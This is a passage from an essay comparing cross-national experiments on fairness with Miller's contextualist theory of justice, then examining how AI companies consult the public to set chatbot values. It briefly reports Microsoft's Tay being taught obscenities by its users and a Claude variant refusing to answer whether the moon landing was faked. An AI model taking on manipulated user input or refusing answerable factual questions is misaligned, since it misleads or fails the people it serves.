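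### Luck and merit in sixty countries

A better way to compare views of fairness is to ask people who have nothing to gain. *Fairness Across the World*, by Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen, Erik Sørensen and Bertil Tungodden, reports a study that did this with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, which have about 80 per cent of the world's population. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, the paper came out in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026.

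According to *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020), an early presentation of the results, the polling company Gallup surveyed representative samples in 2018, with at least 1,000 people in each country and more in China, India and Russia. Each participant decided how to divide real money between two workers the researchers had hired online. One worker had earned 6 dollars and the other nothing. The participant could leave the amounts unchanged, move some of the money, or make the amounts equal.

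The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three versions. In the first, the worker with the money had won a lottery. In the second, she had done better at the task. In the third, she had again won a lottery, but half of any money the participant moved was lost.

| Version | Leave it | Move some | Make equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | $6 and $0 | $4.50 and $1.50 | $3 and $3 |
| Merit | $6 and $0 | $4.50 and $1.50 | $3 and $3 |
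| Luck, with a cost | $6 and $0 | $3.60 and $1.20 | $2 and $2 |
| Inequality score | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The inequality score is the difference between the two payments divided by their sum. Rutar (2026), in *The world's inequality paradox*, reports that it averaged 0.366 after a lottery and 0.678 when the better worker had earned the money. The cost of moving money affected the score much less than how the money had been obtained. This counts against the view that people tolerate inequality mainly because removing it would be wasteful.

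The researchers sorted people into three types. Meritocrats accept inequality that comes from performance but not from luck, libertarians accept both, and egalitarians accept neither. According to Rutar, the published estimates for the whole sample are 37 per cent meritocrats, 37 per cent libertarians and 27 per cent egalitarians, which add up to 101 because of rounding. Meritocrats were most common in Canada, at 70 per cent, followed by Australia at 68 and Italy at 65. Libertarians were most common in China, at 71 per cent, followed by Vietnam at 64 and Uganda at 63.

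The share of people worldwide who hold a moral view depends on whether we weight countries or people equally. In Canada, 70 per cent of people are meritocrats. In China, 71 per cent are libertarians, so at most 29 per cent can be meritocrats. Weighting the two countries equally gives an average of at most about 50 per cent meritocrats. That falls to at most about 30 per cent if each person counts equally, because China has some 35 times as many people. Neither average shows that the majority view differs between the two countries.

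The working paper *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the differences between countries largely come from disagreement about luck. When a lottery gave all the money to one of two workers, most Norwegians split it equally, while most Chinese participants let the winner keep it. Tungodden told Science Norway (*Which inequalities do people think are okay?*) that he considers meritocracy a Western idea rather than a global one. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) found that meritocrats were more common in richer countries, with a correlation of about 0.62 between their share and the logarithm of national income per person. The study can't establish whether people adopt meritocratic views because their institutions reward merit or build such institutions because they already hold those views.

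### What the lottery results mean for Miller

Two people who do paid work for the same employer and never meet have at most an instrumental relationship, so under Miller's theory their pay should depend on desert. Nearly three-quarters of participants let the better worker keep more. This seems to support Miller only in part, because about half of these participants count as libertarians, who would have let a lottery winner keep more too. Only the meritocrats clearly treated performance as the reason the difference was justified. If the estimates are right, meritocrats are a minority of the world's public and a small minority of China's.

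Miller could reply that some of the others misunderstood the case or were picturing a different one. Tungodden himself says that "luck" may not mean the same thing everywhere, and that in some cultures everything that happens has a meaning. Someone who believes fate chose the winner may think the winner was supposed to have the money. Other participants may have thought the result unfair but felt it wasn't their place to overrule the employer. Researchers could check by asking participants why they thought the winner won and whether they felt entitled to change the outcome.

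Someone who believes people should be paid what they deserve might also have objected that the better worker got all the money even if she won narrowly. If one worker completes 51 items and the other 49, equal pay is much closer to what they deserve than 6 dollars for one and nothing for the other. Someone who equalised the payments for this reason would count as an egalitarian.

A further difficulty with the three types is that nobody judged both a lottery and a contest, so the researchers inferred the types from the totals in separate groups. They counted the share who equalised earnings from performance as egalitarians, the share who accepted inequality from luck as libertarians, and the rest as meritocrats. With this method, people who answer at random make a country look less meritocratic. If 70 of every 100 people are meritocrats and the other 30 toss a coin between leaving the money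 and equalising it, the method will report 15 libertarians and 15 egalitarians, though there are none of either. But random answers can't explain the Chinese result, because people who toss a coin leave the winner's money alone only half the time.

These problems make the exact percentages uncertain, but a difference as large as the one between Norway and China is unlikely to disappear. It is harder to say what kind of difference it is, because everyone judged the same relationship. A later experiment, described by Urban (2025) in *Fair or Unfair?*, changed the recipients. Over 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway decided whether to equalise rewards between two children who had done the same task. Norwegians were again far more inclined to equalise, and they cared more about whether the reward came from merit or luck, so the difference is not limited to views about adult workers' pay. But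 the children were strangers to the adults, and the experiment didn't look at families or friends.

Another survey, of 64,000 people in 60 countries, did ask about relationships. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, used it to study how far people's altruism depends on who benefits. By "universalism" they mean being as altruistic towards strangers as towards people closer to you, which is different from universalism about justice. An earlier version, *Moral Universalism* (2022), reports that universalism varies widely within and between countries, and that nearly all of this variation is due to people's moral views about how to treat different relationships. So the public does not agree on how much relationships matter. But the survey concerns how generous people want to be to each group, and Miller's question is which principle they apply. A woman could give more to her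 cousins than to strangers while dividing by need within each group.

Finally, people who agree about what is fair can still disagree about whether their own society is fair. If only one of two meritocrats thinks the rich in their country became rich by luck, only she will call its inequality unfair. NHH's *Fairness Across the World* (2026) makes this point about redistribution. Polls about actual incomes therefore mix people's principles with their beliefs about the facts. The experiment avoids this by telling participants where the money came from, so it is better evidence of their principles.

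### Whom should the car spare?

*The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, collected far more answers than any of these studies. The researchers built a website where visitors decided what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and someone is bound to die. For example, the car might either run over two elderly pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and kill the two children inside. The website collected about 40 million decisions, in ten languages, from people in 233 countries and territories.

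The dilemmas varied nine features, including how many would die, their age, sex and social status, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Around the world, visitors tended to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by how similar their answers were and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster is largely Latin American countries and countries with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, and the preference for sparing humans over pets was weaker in the Southern cluster. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. People in countries with greater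 economic inequality distinguished more between victims of high and low social status.

The visitors were volunteers who had come across the website. Among those who gave details about themselves, most were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. A cluster therefore reflects the views of a certain kind of internet user in each country. Millions of extra answers make the estimates more precise without making the sample more representative.

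The website also forced people to choose which side to spare. In a published comment, Bigman and Gray (2020) reported studies in which people could also say that the car should treat both sides the same. They overwhelmingly wanted it to ignore age, gender and status. In the original dilemmas, a visitor who thinks all lives count equally still has to choose who dies, and a slight sympathy for children may decide her answer. Researchers who add up such answers will find a preference for the young that few people would want cars to follow.

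Awad and colleagues later tested older versions of the problem on 70,000 people in 42 countries. In one, a bystander can save five workers by diverting a runaway trolley towards one worker. In another, he can save them only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. People in every country found diverting the trolley more acceptable than pushing the man, but the proportion who accepted each act varied between countries. In the first experiment, too, people from different countries often leaned the same way but not equally strongly.

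These findings reveal little about justice between people in continuing relationships. The people in the dilemmas are strangers who have not worked together, made promises or shared the costs of anything, and the survivors will have no further relationship with those who die. Nobody can divide the harm, take turns or make up for it later. The only feature resembling desert is whether a pedestrian is breaking the law. Miller's theory is about how judgements change when people become workmates, relatives or fellow citizens, and the experiment did not vary any of these relationships. Someone could agree with every choice the Eastern cluster made and still divide a bonus pool in any way. Whether a car should behave differently in different countries is a separate question about how to use such findings.

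### Students and everyone else

Groups within a country can also disagree, sometimes more than countries do. In 1993 Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias asked richer and poorer people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities about acts that are offensive but harm nobody, such as a family eating its pet dog after a car has killed it. Their judgments depended more on social class than on city, and well-educated people in Brazil and the United States agreed with each other more than with their poorer neighbours. The study was about taboos, not fair shares, but it shows why comparing students in several countries can make the countries seem more alike than they are.

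This matters for Miller because much of his evidence about need comes from students. American students are less religious than the average American, and they choose differently in ultimatum games from other adults, both urban and rural.

But a difference in one task doesn't show that students differ in every task. Gilgen's students divided things much as the Swiss public did, except for scholarships. In dividing scholarships, the students in Bern were closer to the Swiss public than to the students at Princeton.

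Views on fairness also vary with age and family background. In *Attitudes to inequality*, Almås and colleagues describe an experiment in which a representative sample of Norwegian 15-year-olds could equalise the earnings of two people, one of whom had earned three times as much as the other by producing more. Those from families with little money and education did so more often. In another Norwegian study, most fifth-graders were egalitarians, but from seventh grade on most were meritocrats.

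Experience also seems to change people's views. The same chapter cites research in which a spell of unemployment made people less willing to recognise that someone had earned her money. In Georgia and Sierra Leone, people more exposed to war became more egalitarian towards their own group but not towards outsiders. Experience can therefore affect both which principles people favour and how much their relationship to others matters to them.

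These findings complicate Miller's correction for self-interest. The 15-year-olds who divided other people's earnings had nothing to gain, but their answers still varied with their family's position. It is easier for a researcher to remove someone's stake in a case than the effect of that person's upbringing. It also isn't obvious that researchers should correct for upbringing, since poorer teenagers may have noticed something that richer ones have missed about how people come to earn more.

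### What the comparisons establish

The evidence is strongest for a shared list of principles. Equal division and reward for performance have supporters in very different countries, and most Maltese and Czech respondents agreed that a just society must meet basic needs. But there is much less comparable evidence about need outside rich countries, because *Fairness Across the World* didn't cover it. The studies also don't show that the list is complete, because the researchers chose which principles people could express. For example, participants who know only which worker won a lottery can't show that they think an older worker should get more because of her age, or that a worker from their own village has a stronger claim.

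The weight people give to these principles varies. Countries differ greatly in how much inequality people accept after a lottery, and groups within a country differ too. This evidence is limited because it mostly covers how people weigh equality against luck or performance. It doesn't show how far a Canadian or a Ugandan would depart from rewarding performance to meet a colleague's need.

Nobody has measured well whether people in different countries pair the principles with the same contexts. *Fairness Across the World* has excellent samples but covers only one relationship. Gilgen's study covers four situations, but her samples come from one country's public and two universities. To find out, researchers would have to run a version of her study that varies only the relationship, and run it in many countries.

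Researchers would also have to ask what people expect of each relationship. Suppose workers in one country change employers every year, while workers in another stay with one firm for life, and the firm houses them and pays for their children's schooling. If people in the second country divide a bonus by need, they may agree with Miller that need suits communities and regard the firm as one. If they describe the firm as purely commercial and still divide by need, they reject his pairing. Researchers could not distinguish these two possibilities if they recorded only how people divided the money.

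## Asking the public how AI systems should behave

Companies that build AI systems have also started to collect people's moral views. Unlike Miller, they do this because they have to decide how a product should treat hundreds of millions of users, whether or not anyone has settled what justice is. But they face the same choices as other researchers about whom to ask, whether to ask about principles or cases, and how to combine the answers.

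### Ratings, rules and tests

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that learn to predict text from huge amounts of writing. Developers then train the model further to behave like a helpful assistant. They can incorporate public views in this second stage as ratings or rules.

To collect ratings, a developer shows people two answers to the same request and asks which is better. It trains a second model to predict these preferences, and then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the second model would score highly. A common formula for the prediction gives answers A and B the scores *a* and *b*, and assumes that

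P(a rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

If 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, A's score is about 0.4 higher. Training then pushes the chatbot towards A for everyone, including people like the 40 who preferred B. But ratings can also reflect judgements that depend on context and that nobody has put into words. If raters like advice on bonuses that rewards performance and advice on family money that puts need first, the chatbot can learn to give both, even if no one notices that the principle has changed.

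A developer can instead write down how the model should behave and train it to follow the text. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a model's values much more easily when they come from written principles than when they come from the opaque choices of paid raters.

Researchers can also use public views to test a finished model. They ask it survey questions and compare its answers with those of some population. The result doesn't change the model unless the developer acts on it.

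### A thousand Americans vote on rules

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The invitation appears in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes what the researchers did with the answers.

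Anthropic already trained its chatbot, Claude, with a method called Constitutional AI. The developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution. During training, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices take the place of human ratings. Anthropic's staff had written the existing constitution, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The experiment replaced this constitution with principles from the public.

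A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers couldn't match for race because the company didn't track it. They screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023 only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large minority. Some of those people will since have dealt with such systems without choosing to, for instance when applying for a job.

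Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, including "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities", and each participant had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything that training couldn't achieve, which left 275 statements. One of the statements they removed was that the AI should report illegal activity. Removing it was reasonable for a chatbot that could only write text, but the results therefore don't show what the public thought about an AI that informs on its users.

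### How votes became rules

Huang and colleagues did not simply take the most popular statements. Software first sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' levels of support:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

The table shows how this works for three invented statements if group A contains 65 per cent of participants.

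| Support in group A | Support in group B | Support overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 40% | 78% | 0.40 |
| 90% | 79% | 86% | 0.71 |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

The last two statements are equally popular overall, but the third scores higher because the groups agree about it. More than three-quarters of participants support the first, but it scores badly because most of group B doesn't support it.

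The researchers took statements from the top of the list until they had 95 different ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so only the third statement would have been included. They matched the numbers to make the two constitutions easier to compare, and acknowledge that there was no true threshold.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. It's a demanding kind, because a statement needed the support of at least 72 per cent of each group. But the formula protects only people whose votes differ enough for the software to treat them as a group. If a religious minority made up 4 per cent of each group, all its members could vote against a statement and hardly lower its score.

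The researchers also had to reword the statements as instructions for choosing between two answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They tried to change as little as possible, but the rewording alters the meaning. An assistant can satisfy the first rule by being respectful enough, whereas under the second it must always choose the more respectful answer. Someone who voted for the first might prefer the blunter of two respectful answers.

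Huang and colleagues found that participants mostly agreed. The typical statement was about as divisive as one that 85 per cent of voters support and 10 per cent oppose. That is encouraging, but nearly anyone can agree that a chatbot should be honest and kind. People are more likely to disagree about what it should do when the two conflict, such as when a man asks for its opinion of his bad novel. The consultation didn't ask participants how to weigh one principle against another, and Huang and colleagues say that this left the trade-offs to the model.

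### What the public's rules changed

The researchers trained two models in the same way, except that one used Anthropic's constitution and the other used the public's. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and making answers accessible to people with disabilities. The public's rules more often described what the model should do, while Anthropic's tended to describe what it should avoid.

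The two models did equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. They rated the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless, but the 22-point gap on the rating scale implies that it would win only about 53 per cent of comparisons.

The two models differed more clearly on a test of social stereotypes, which includes questions that can't be answered from the passage provided. For example, a passage might mention an old man and a young man and then ask which of them couldn't work his phone. The model trained on the public's rules relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories, including age, gender and disability. It was also more likely to answer questions that evidence can settle. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained why scientists think the landing was real,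 while the other model refused to answer.

On questions adapted from American opinion polls, the model trained on the public's rules gave answers less similar to the public's opinions than the other model did. Its scores were 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give a political opinion, as one would expect from rules about impartiality.

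So a model can behave as the public wants without reflecting the public's opinions. A voter may feel strongly about gun control and still not want a chatbot to take any side on it, even her own. If the public has said it wants chatbots to stay neutral, a developer who trained a model to match opinion polls would be going against the public's wishes.

None of these comparisons measures how closely the model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that nobody had investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle. Without such a measure, we can't be sure which of the public's rules caused which differences.

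The experiment also couldn't have shown whether participants were contextualists, because they judged general rules about "the AI" with no description of who was using it or for what. They could have proposed a rule such as "When someone is dividing a bonus, favour the best performers", but few people would think of one, and it would have needed wide support from voters who were mostly judging much broader statements. The scoring favours rules that nearly everyone finds acceptable without knowing the situation, so a public consisting only of practising contextualists could have produced the same list.

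### Ranking answers for OpenAI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that sets out how it wants its models to behave. By February 2025 it had begun pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed both its models' behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, reports a study that asked people only about examples, not proposed rules.

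The study had about 1,000 participants, who lived in 19 countries and originally came from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

Without reading the Model Spec, each participant looked at 5 to 20 requests to which people might reasonably want different responses, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI generated three of the answers to represent different opinions about the best response, and took the fourth from one of its existing models. One request, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, was for a sexually explicit novella about a honeymoon on Santorini.

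The Americans on Polis supplied principles and left the model to apply them to cases. OpenAI's participants instead judged cases, and OpenAI looked for principles that would fit their judgements, much as Rawls in his early work proposed to do with other people's verdicts. Starting from cases avoids vague rules that people accept without thinking through what they imply. But a participant might rank an explicit story first because she believes adults should be free to read what they like, or just because she found the other answers preachy.

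OpenAI compared the rankings with the Model Spec by giving the document to a language model and having it rank the same answers. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of answers, as its mention of "pairwise preferences" suggests, a random ranking would have scored 50 per cent, and a typical participant would have disagreed with the model about roughly one of the six pairs in each set of four answers.

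This figure probably overstates people's agreement with the document itself. OpenAI notes that the language model had already been trained on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the text. Where the Model Spec was unclear, the model may have ranked the answers as people would, and so agreed with the participants for reasons that had little to do with the text.

Agreement was highest on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about whether the model should write political content, sexual or graphic content, or criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

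### What OpenAI changed and what it declined

OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into new rules. In one, a researcher read the participants' judgements and proposed changes, and a language model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them. In the other, a language model proposed the changes and kept those that brought the document closer to the participants' rankings. The automatic method could handle more people but missed some things. For example, only the researcher realised from the rankings that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs that someone was suicidal.

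OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's post, gives the wording of one change OpenAI adopted. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, and adds that this applies to any topic, politician, party or campaign. This makes the rule clearer but hardly changes the principle.

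OpenAI did not adopt two larger proposals, according to OwnYourAI and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI declined because this could let people target individuals on a huge scale. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change until it had done more work on safeguards.

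The decision on political content resembles one of Miller's corrections. A participant shown a request for a leaflet aimed at young mothers in Ohio judges one leaflet, while OpenAI has to consider a campaign that produces a different message for every voter in the state. OpenAI says participants judged each case without weighing such effects. If they would have changed their minds after hearing about the danger, OpenAI corrected their view by their own standards, but otherwise it overruled them.

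Nobody knows which of these happened, because OpenAI didn't go back to the participants with its reasons or final proposals. OpenAI might still have been right to overrule them, since it bears the responsibility for large-scale manipulation. But a company that wants to say its rules reflect public views should find out whether the public would accept its corrections. A simple way to do this would have been to describe the risk to half of the participants and compare their rankings with the other half's.

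OpenAI's method also looked for preferences that participants shared. The company recognises that some disagreements reflect cultural divisions that no single default could resolve, and leaves them for later research.

### What the companies have done since

Anthropic used at least one result of its experiment. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle about respecting the rights of disabled people, which came from this research. In January 2026 it published a new, much longer constitution and said it had asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for comments. Experts may well give better advice than a random sample of adults, but the company can't learn what the public thinks from their comments.

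OpenAI has kept revising its *Model Spec*. The 27 October version (2025) begins with three general principles: give users as much help and freedom as is safe, minimise harm, and choose sensible defaults. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* links to a December 2025 version.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains how the company changes the document. Any employee can propose a change, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final text. OpenAI says that public feedback has led to many changes, and that it is investing in consultations like the one in 2025. It doesn't give the public a vote on the text or say how much support would oblige it to change a rule. As with the US Army's survey of soldiers in the Second World War, the people who answer can influence the rules, but the organization decides what goes into them.

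OpenAI also relies on users' choices to handle some moral disagreement. Many of its rules are defaults, which a user or a business that builds on the model can change. For example, the model should normally not be abusive, but it may mock a user who asks to be mocked. The public therefore doesn't have to agree about every default. But being able to change the defaults doesn't help people who are affected by the system and don't control its settings, such as a job applicant whose application an employer's chatbot summarises. Users and businesses also can't change the hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, so it matters more whose views OpenAI took into account for those rules.

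### Keeping track of who the raters are

When a developer trains a model on ratings, it usually combines them without asking who gave them. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) records who gave each rating. It covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, who first described themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot. They then had 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. The samples from the United Kingdom and the United States match the census. The researchers encouraged conversations about values and controversial issues, where they expected people to disagree.

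The main lesson of the paper's three case studies is that developers need to consider carefully who supplies the ratings. Suppose, for example, that people in two countries rate two models out of 100.

| | Country A | Country B | Average if 85% of raters are from A | Average if 70% are from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70 | 50 | 67 | 64 |
| Model Y | 60 | 80 | 63 | 66 |

Model X wins with the first group of raters and model Y wins with the second, though nobody has changed her mind. The result depends on whom the developer recruited, so a developer who saw only the averages might mistake its raters' preference for the public's.

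PRISM is also useful for testing theories like Miller's. It records both what each person says they want in general and how that person rates particular answers, so researchers can check whether the two match. Freiman and Nichols had to use separate groups of participants to compare abstract and concrete judgements of desert.

But PRISM wouldn't provide a clean test of contextualism. Participants had their own conversations, so one might ask about her father's will and another about immigration. If a woman gives high ratings to an answer about family that puts need first and an answer about work that rewards effort, her ratings could reflect the relationship, the topic, or how well the model wrote.

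### Choosing a principle from behind the veil

Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, asked people to choose a principle of distribution for an AI system to follow. Participants joined a group whose members each harvested trees in their own field. Some fields were full of trees and others had very few. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should try to maximize the group's total harvest, which meant mostly helping those with the best fields, or give priority to the worst-off.

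Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, while others chose without knowing, as in Rawls's thought experiment. Across five studies with 2,508 participants, those who didn't know were more likely to tell the assistant to help the worst-off. They also mentioned fairness more often in explaining their choice, and neither their politics nor their attitude to risk adequately explained it. When they later learned which field they had and could choose again, they were more likely to stand by their first choice, even if changing it would have benefited them.

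This result seems to support Rawls much more than Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment did, but the two studies offered different choices. Most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups preferred a rule with a guaranteed minimum, which Weidinger's participants could not choose. Like visitors to the Moral Machine, they had to pick one of two alternatives. Someone who wanted the assistant to bring everyone up to a decent harvest and then maximise the total could come closest by telling it to help the worst-off.

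The result is more useful as evidence about method. Miller wants to correct people's opinions for self-interest, and the veil of ignorance does this before they answer. A developer could use the same technique by asking people to choose a rule for an AI that screens job applications before telling them whether to imagine themselves as the employer or an applicant.

The relationship was always the same, so the experiment doesn't test whether people's principles depend on it. Desert also had little relevance, because people got the best fields by luck. Someone who thinks that harder workers should get more therefore had no particular reason to favour the owners of those fields.

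### Does a model hold steady views?

After consulting the public and training its model, a developer may want to know whether the model reflects the views of, say, people in Brazil. The obvious test is to give it the questions from a Brazilian survey. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan et al., 2025) examines whether such tests can be trusted.

Khan and colleagues identified three assumptions behind comparisons of language models' views with those of different cultures. The first is that a model's answers stay the same when researchers change a question's format. The second is that a model that resembles a culture on some issues will also resemble that culture on others. The third is that researchers can reliably get a model to take a culture's point of view by telling it to. The team tested leading models on both their stated preferences and the preferences implied by their choices, and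 found that all three assumptions often failed. Small changes in method could alter which culture a model seemed to resemble.

Miller acknowledges that framing affects people too. But when a person gives inconsistent answers, a researcher can ask her to think again and see which answer she stands by. It's less clear what would count as a model's considered judgement if its answer depends on the order of the options.

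This makes it harder to check whether a model has learned to judge by context. Suppose it recommends dividing money by need in 70 per cent of questions about families and 40 per cent of questions about firms. If merely listing the options in a different order moves either figure by 30 points, the gap may have nothing to do with families and firms. Researchers would have to ask each question in many forms and show that the answers depend more on whether the question is about a family or a firm than on how it is worded.

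The findings also limit what a developer can claim after a consultation. It can say that it asked a representative sample and trained the model on the answers. To say that the model reflects the sample's values, it would need evidence that the model's responses stay consistent with those values when users phrase requests in their own way.

### A consultation that could detect contextualism

None of these studies was designed to test contextualism, so it isn't a flaw that they couldn't establish it. The table shows what each lacked for that purpose.

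| Study | What people judged | Did the relationship vary? | Did people deliberate? | Could it detect contextualism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans' votes on rules | General rules | No | They read and voted on each other's statements but didn't discuss them | No |
| Rankings for OpenAI | Answers to specific requests | Not systematically | No, though they gave reasons | At most a hint, from comparing requests that also differ in other ways |
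| PRISM conversations | General preferences and answers in their own conversations | Not systematically | No | At most a hint, for the same reason |
| Choices from behind the veil | Two principles for one situation | No | No | No |
| Tests of cultural alignment | Nothing, because models gave the answers | No | No | No |

A developer could run a better test with OpenAI's format. Participants would see a request from someone who has to divide £3,000 that three people made by selling furniture. One of the three did most of the work and another can't pay her rent. The chatbot's possible answers would recommend dividing the money by work, by need or equally. In one version the three would be sisters, and in another they would be business partners who have little to do with each other outside work. Everyone would rank the answers for both versions, with other requests in between, and some would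 rank one of the versions twice.

If most people preferred the need-based answer for the sisters and the work-based answer for the partners, the developer would have some evidence that the public judges as Miller says. It could then write a rule that depends on the relationship, which people voting on general statements are unlikely to suggest. Participants could also discuss their rankings in small groups and then rank the answers again, to show whether they keep their judgements after hearing other people's objections.

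The rankings would still mix the question of what is fair with the question of what the chatbot should say, as the American experiment with opinion polls showed. Someone might be sure that the sister who can't pay her rent should get more, yet want the chatbot to set out the options and let the family decide. The developer would therefore have to include an answer like that among the choices and ask the two questions separately.

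The relationship between a chatbot and its user also matters, and Miller's theory doesn't cover it. People may want a chatbot to behave differently as a child's tutor, a patient's adviser or an employer's assistant. The Model Spec, for example, already has extra rules for users under 18. Such rules concern what the system owes its user, while Miller's principles concern what the sisters or business partners owe each other. People could agree about one and disagree about the other, so a consultation would need to vary the two relationships separately.

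## Whose moral views should count for an AI system

A well-run consultation may still leave a developer unsure whose answers to follow. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) divides the problem into three decisions: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are), and aggregation (how to combine them into one view that a system can act on).

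Developers can't avoid these decisions by letting the system work out for itself what society wants, because the system would need a procedure for doing so, and the developer has to choose that procedure. Baum gives the example of women's suffrage in the United States. Men voted to enfranchise women, so the people who already had standing decided who else would get it.

A developer's reason for consulting the public should affect whom it asks. It may think that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, or that a large crowd will reach better answers than a few programmers. Baum points out that the second reason is circular unless the standard for "better" comes from outside the crowd. That reason treats public opinion as evidence, so a developer who accepts it should ask the people most likely to be right. A developer who wants to give people a say should ask those who will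 live with the results, however little they know about the subject. For a system that ranks patients for treatment, nurses may be the best source of evidence, but the patients have a better claim to a say.

### Five possible publics

The simplest choice is to follow the users, who chose the system and know what they want from it, but some of the harm it causes may fall on other people. If a self-driving car learns from its passengers, it may learn to drive fast and expose everyone else to more fumes. Baum cites a study in which such cars' energy efficiency varied by 13 per cent depending on their programming. Users may also want a different rule for themselves than for other people. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) describes a survey in which 76 per cent wanted self-driving cars to save the most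 lives in a crash, yet respondents were more willing to buy one that protected its passengers. And if a system learns from every conversation, its heaviest users have the most influence. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who wrote to it on Twitter, and a persistent minority soon taught it obscenities.

Counting everyone the system affects would give the people breathing the fumes a say too. But a system can affect some people far more than others. Suppose one decides who gets intensive care in a region where 50 people a year need it and 100,000 others pay for it. If everyone has an equal vote, the taxpayers could choose stricter rationing to save a few pounds each, and some of the 50 would die. A talk titled *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. That would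 protect the patients, but someone then has to judge how strong each claim is. Some of those affected, such as people not yet born, can't answer, so others have to guess what they would say.

A country's citizens live under the same laws and can vote out a government that regulates AI badly. Savulescu and colleagues think a democracy has some reason to adopt a policy if it matches public preferences. At worst, a national majority could use an AI system against people who cannot vote or are too few to outvote that majority. Many systems also work across borders, so one country's citizens could set the rules for another's.

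Asking all of humanity would leave nobody out because of where they were born. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky once proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. He argued that programmers don't deserve a bigger vote than anyone else. But a world majority could be prejudiced too, and a minority that lost a worldwide vote would have nowhere else to go. Someone would also have to define who counts. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and that robots on factory farms would treat animals very differently if animals' interests counted.

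Experts know more of the relevant facts and have had longer to think. But Savulescu and colleagues warn that relying on philosophers' intuitions could replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". Baum gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, who holds that it is bad to harm people by bringing them into existence but not good to benefit them that way. Benatar concludes that people should stop having children, which would end the human race. Few people would want an AI system to act on that conclusion, however carefully he reached it.

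No single group should decide every question. When users or citizens produce bad results, it is usually because their decisions burden other people. A reasonable approach would be to let users decide what affects only them, such as how blunt a chatbot is with them, and to consult more widely when the burden falls on others.

### How the choice of public decides the outcome

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its assistant should recommend distributing community funds according to need. It surveys people in the only two countries where the assistant has users.

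| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 80 million | 20 million |
| Share of the assistant's users | 30% | 70% |
| Support for the need-based rule | 35% | 75% |

If users think like their compatriots, overall support is

- by population: 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 75 = 43%
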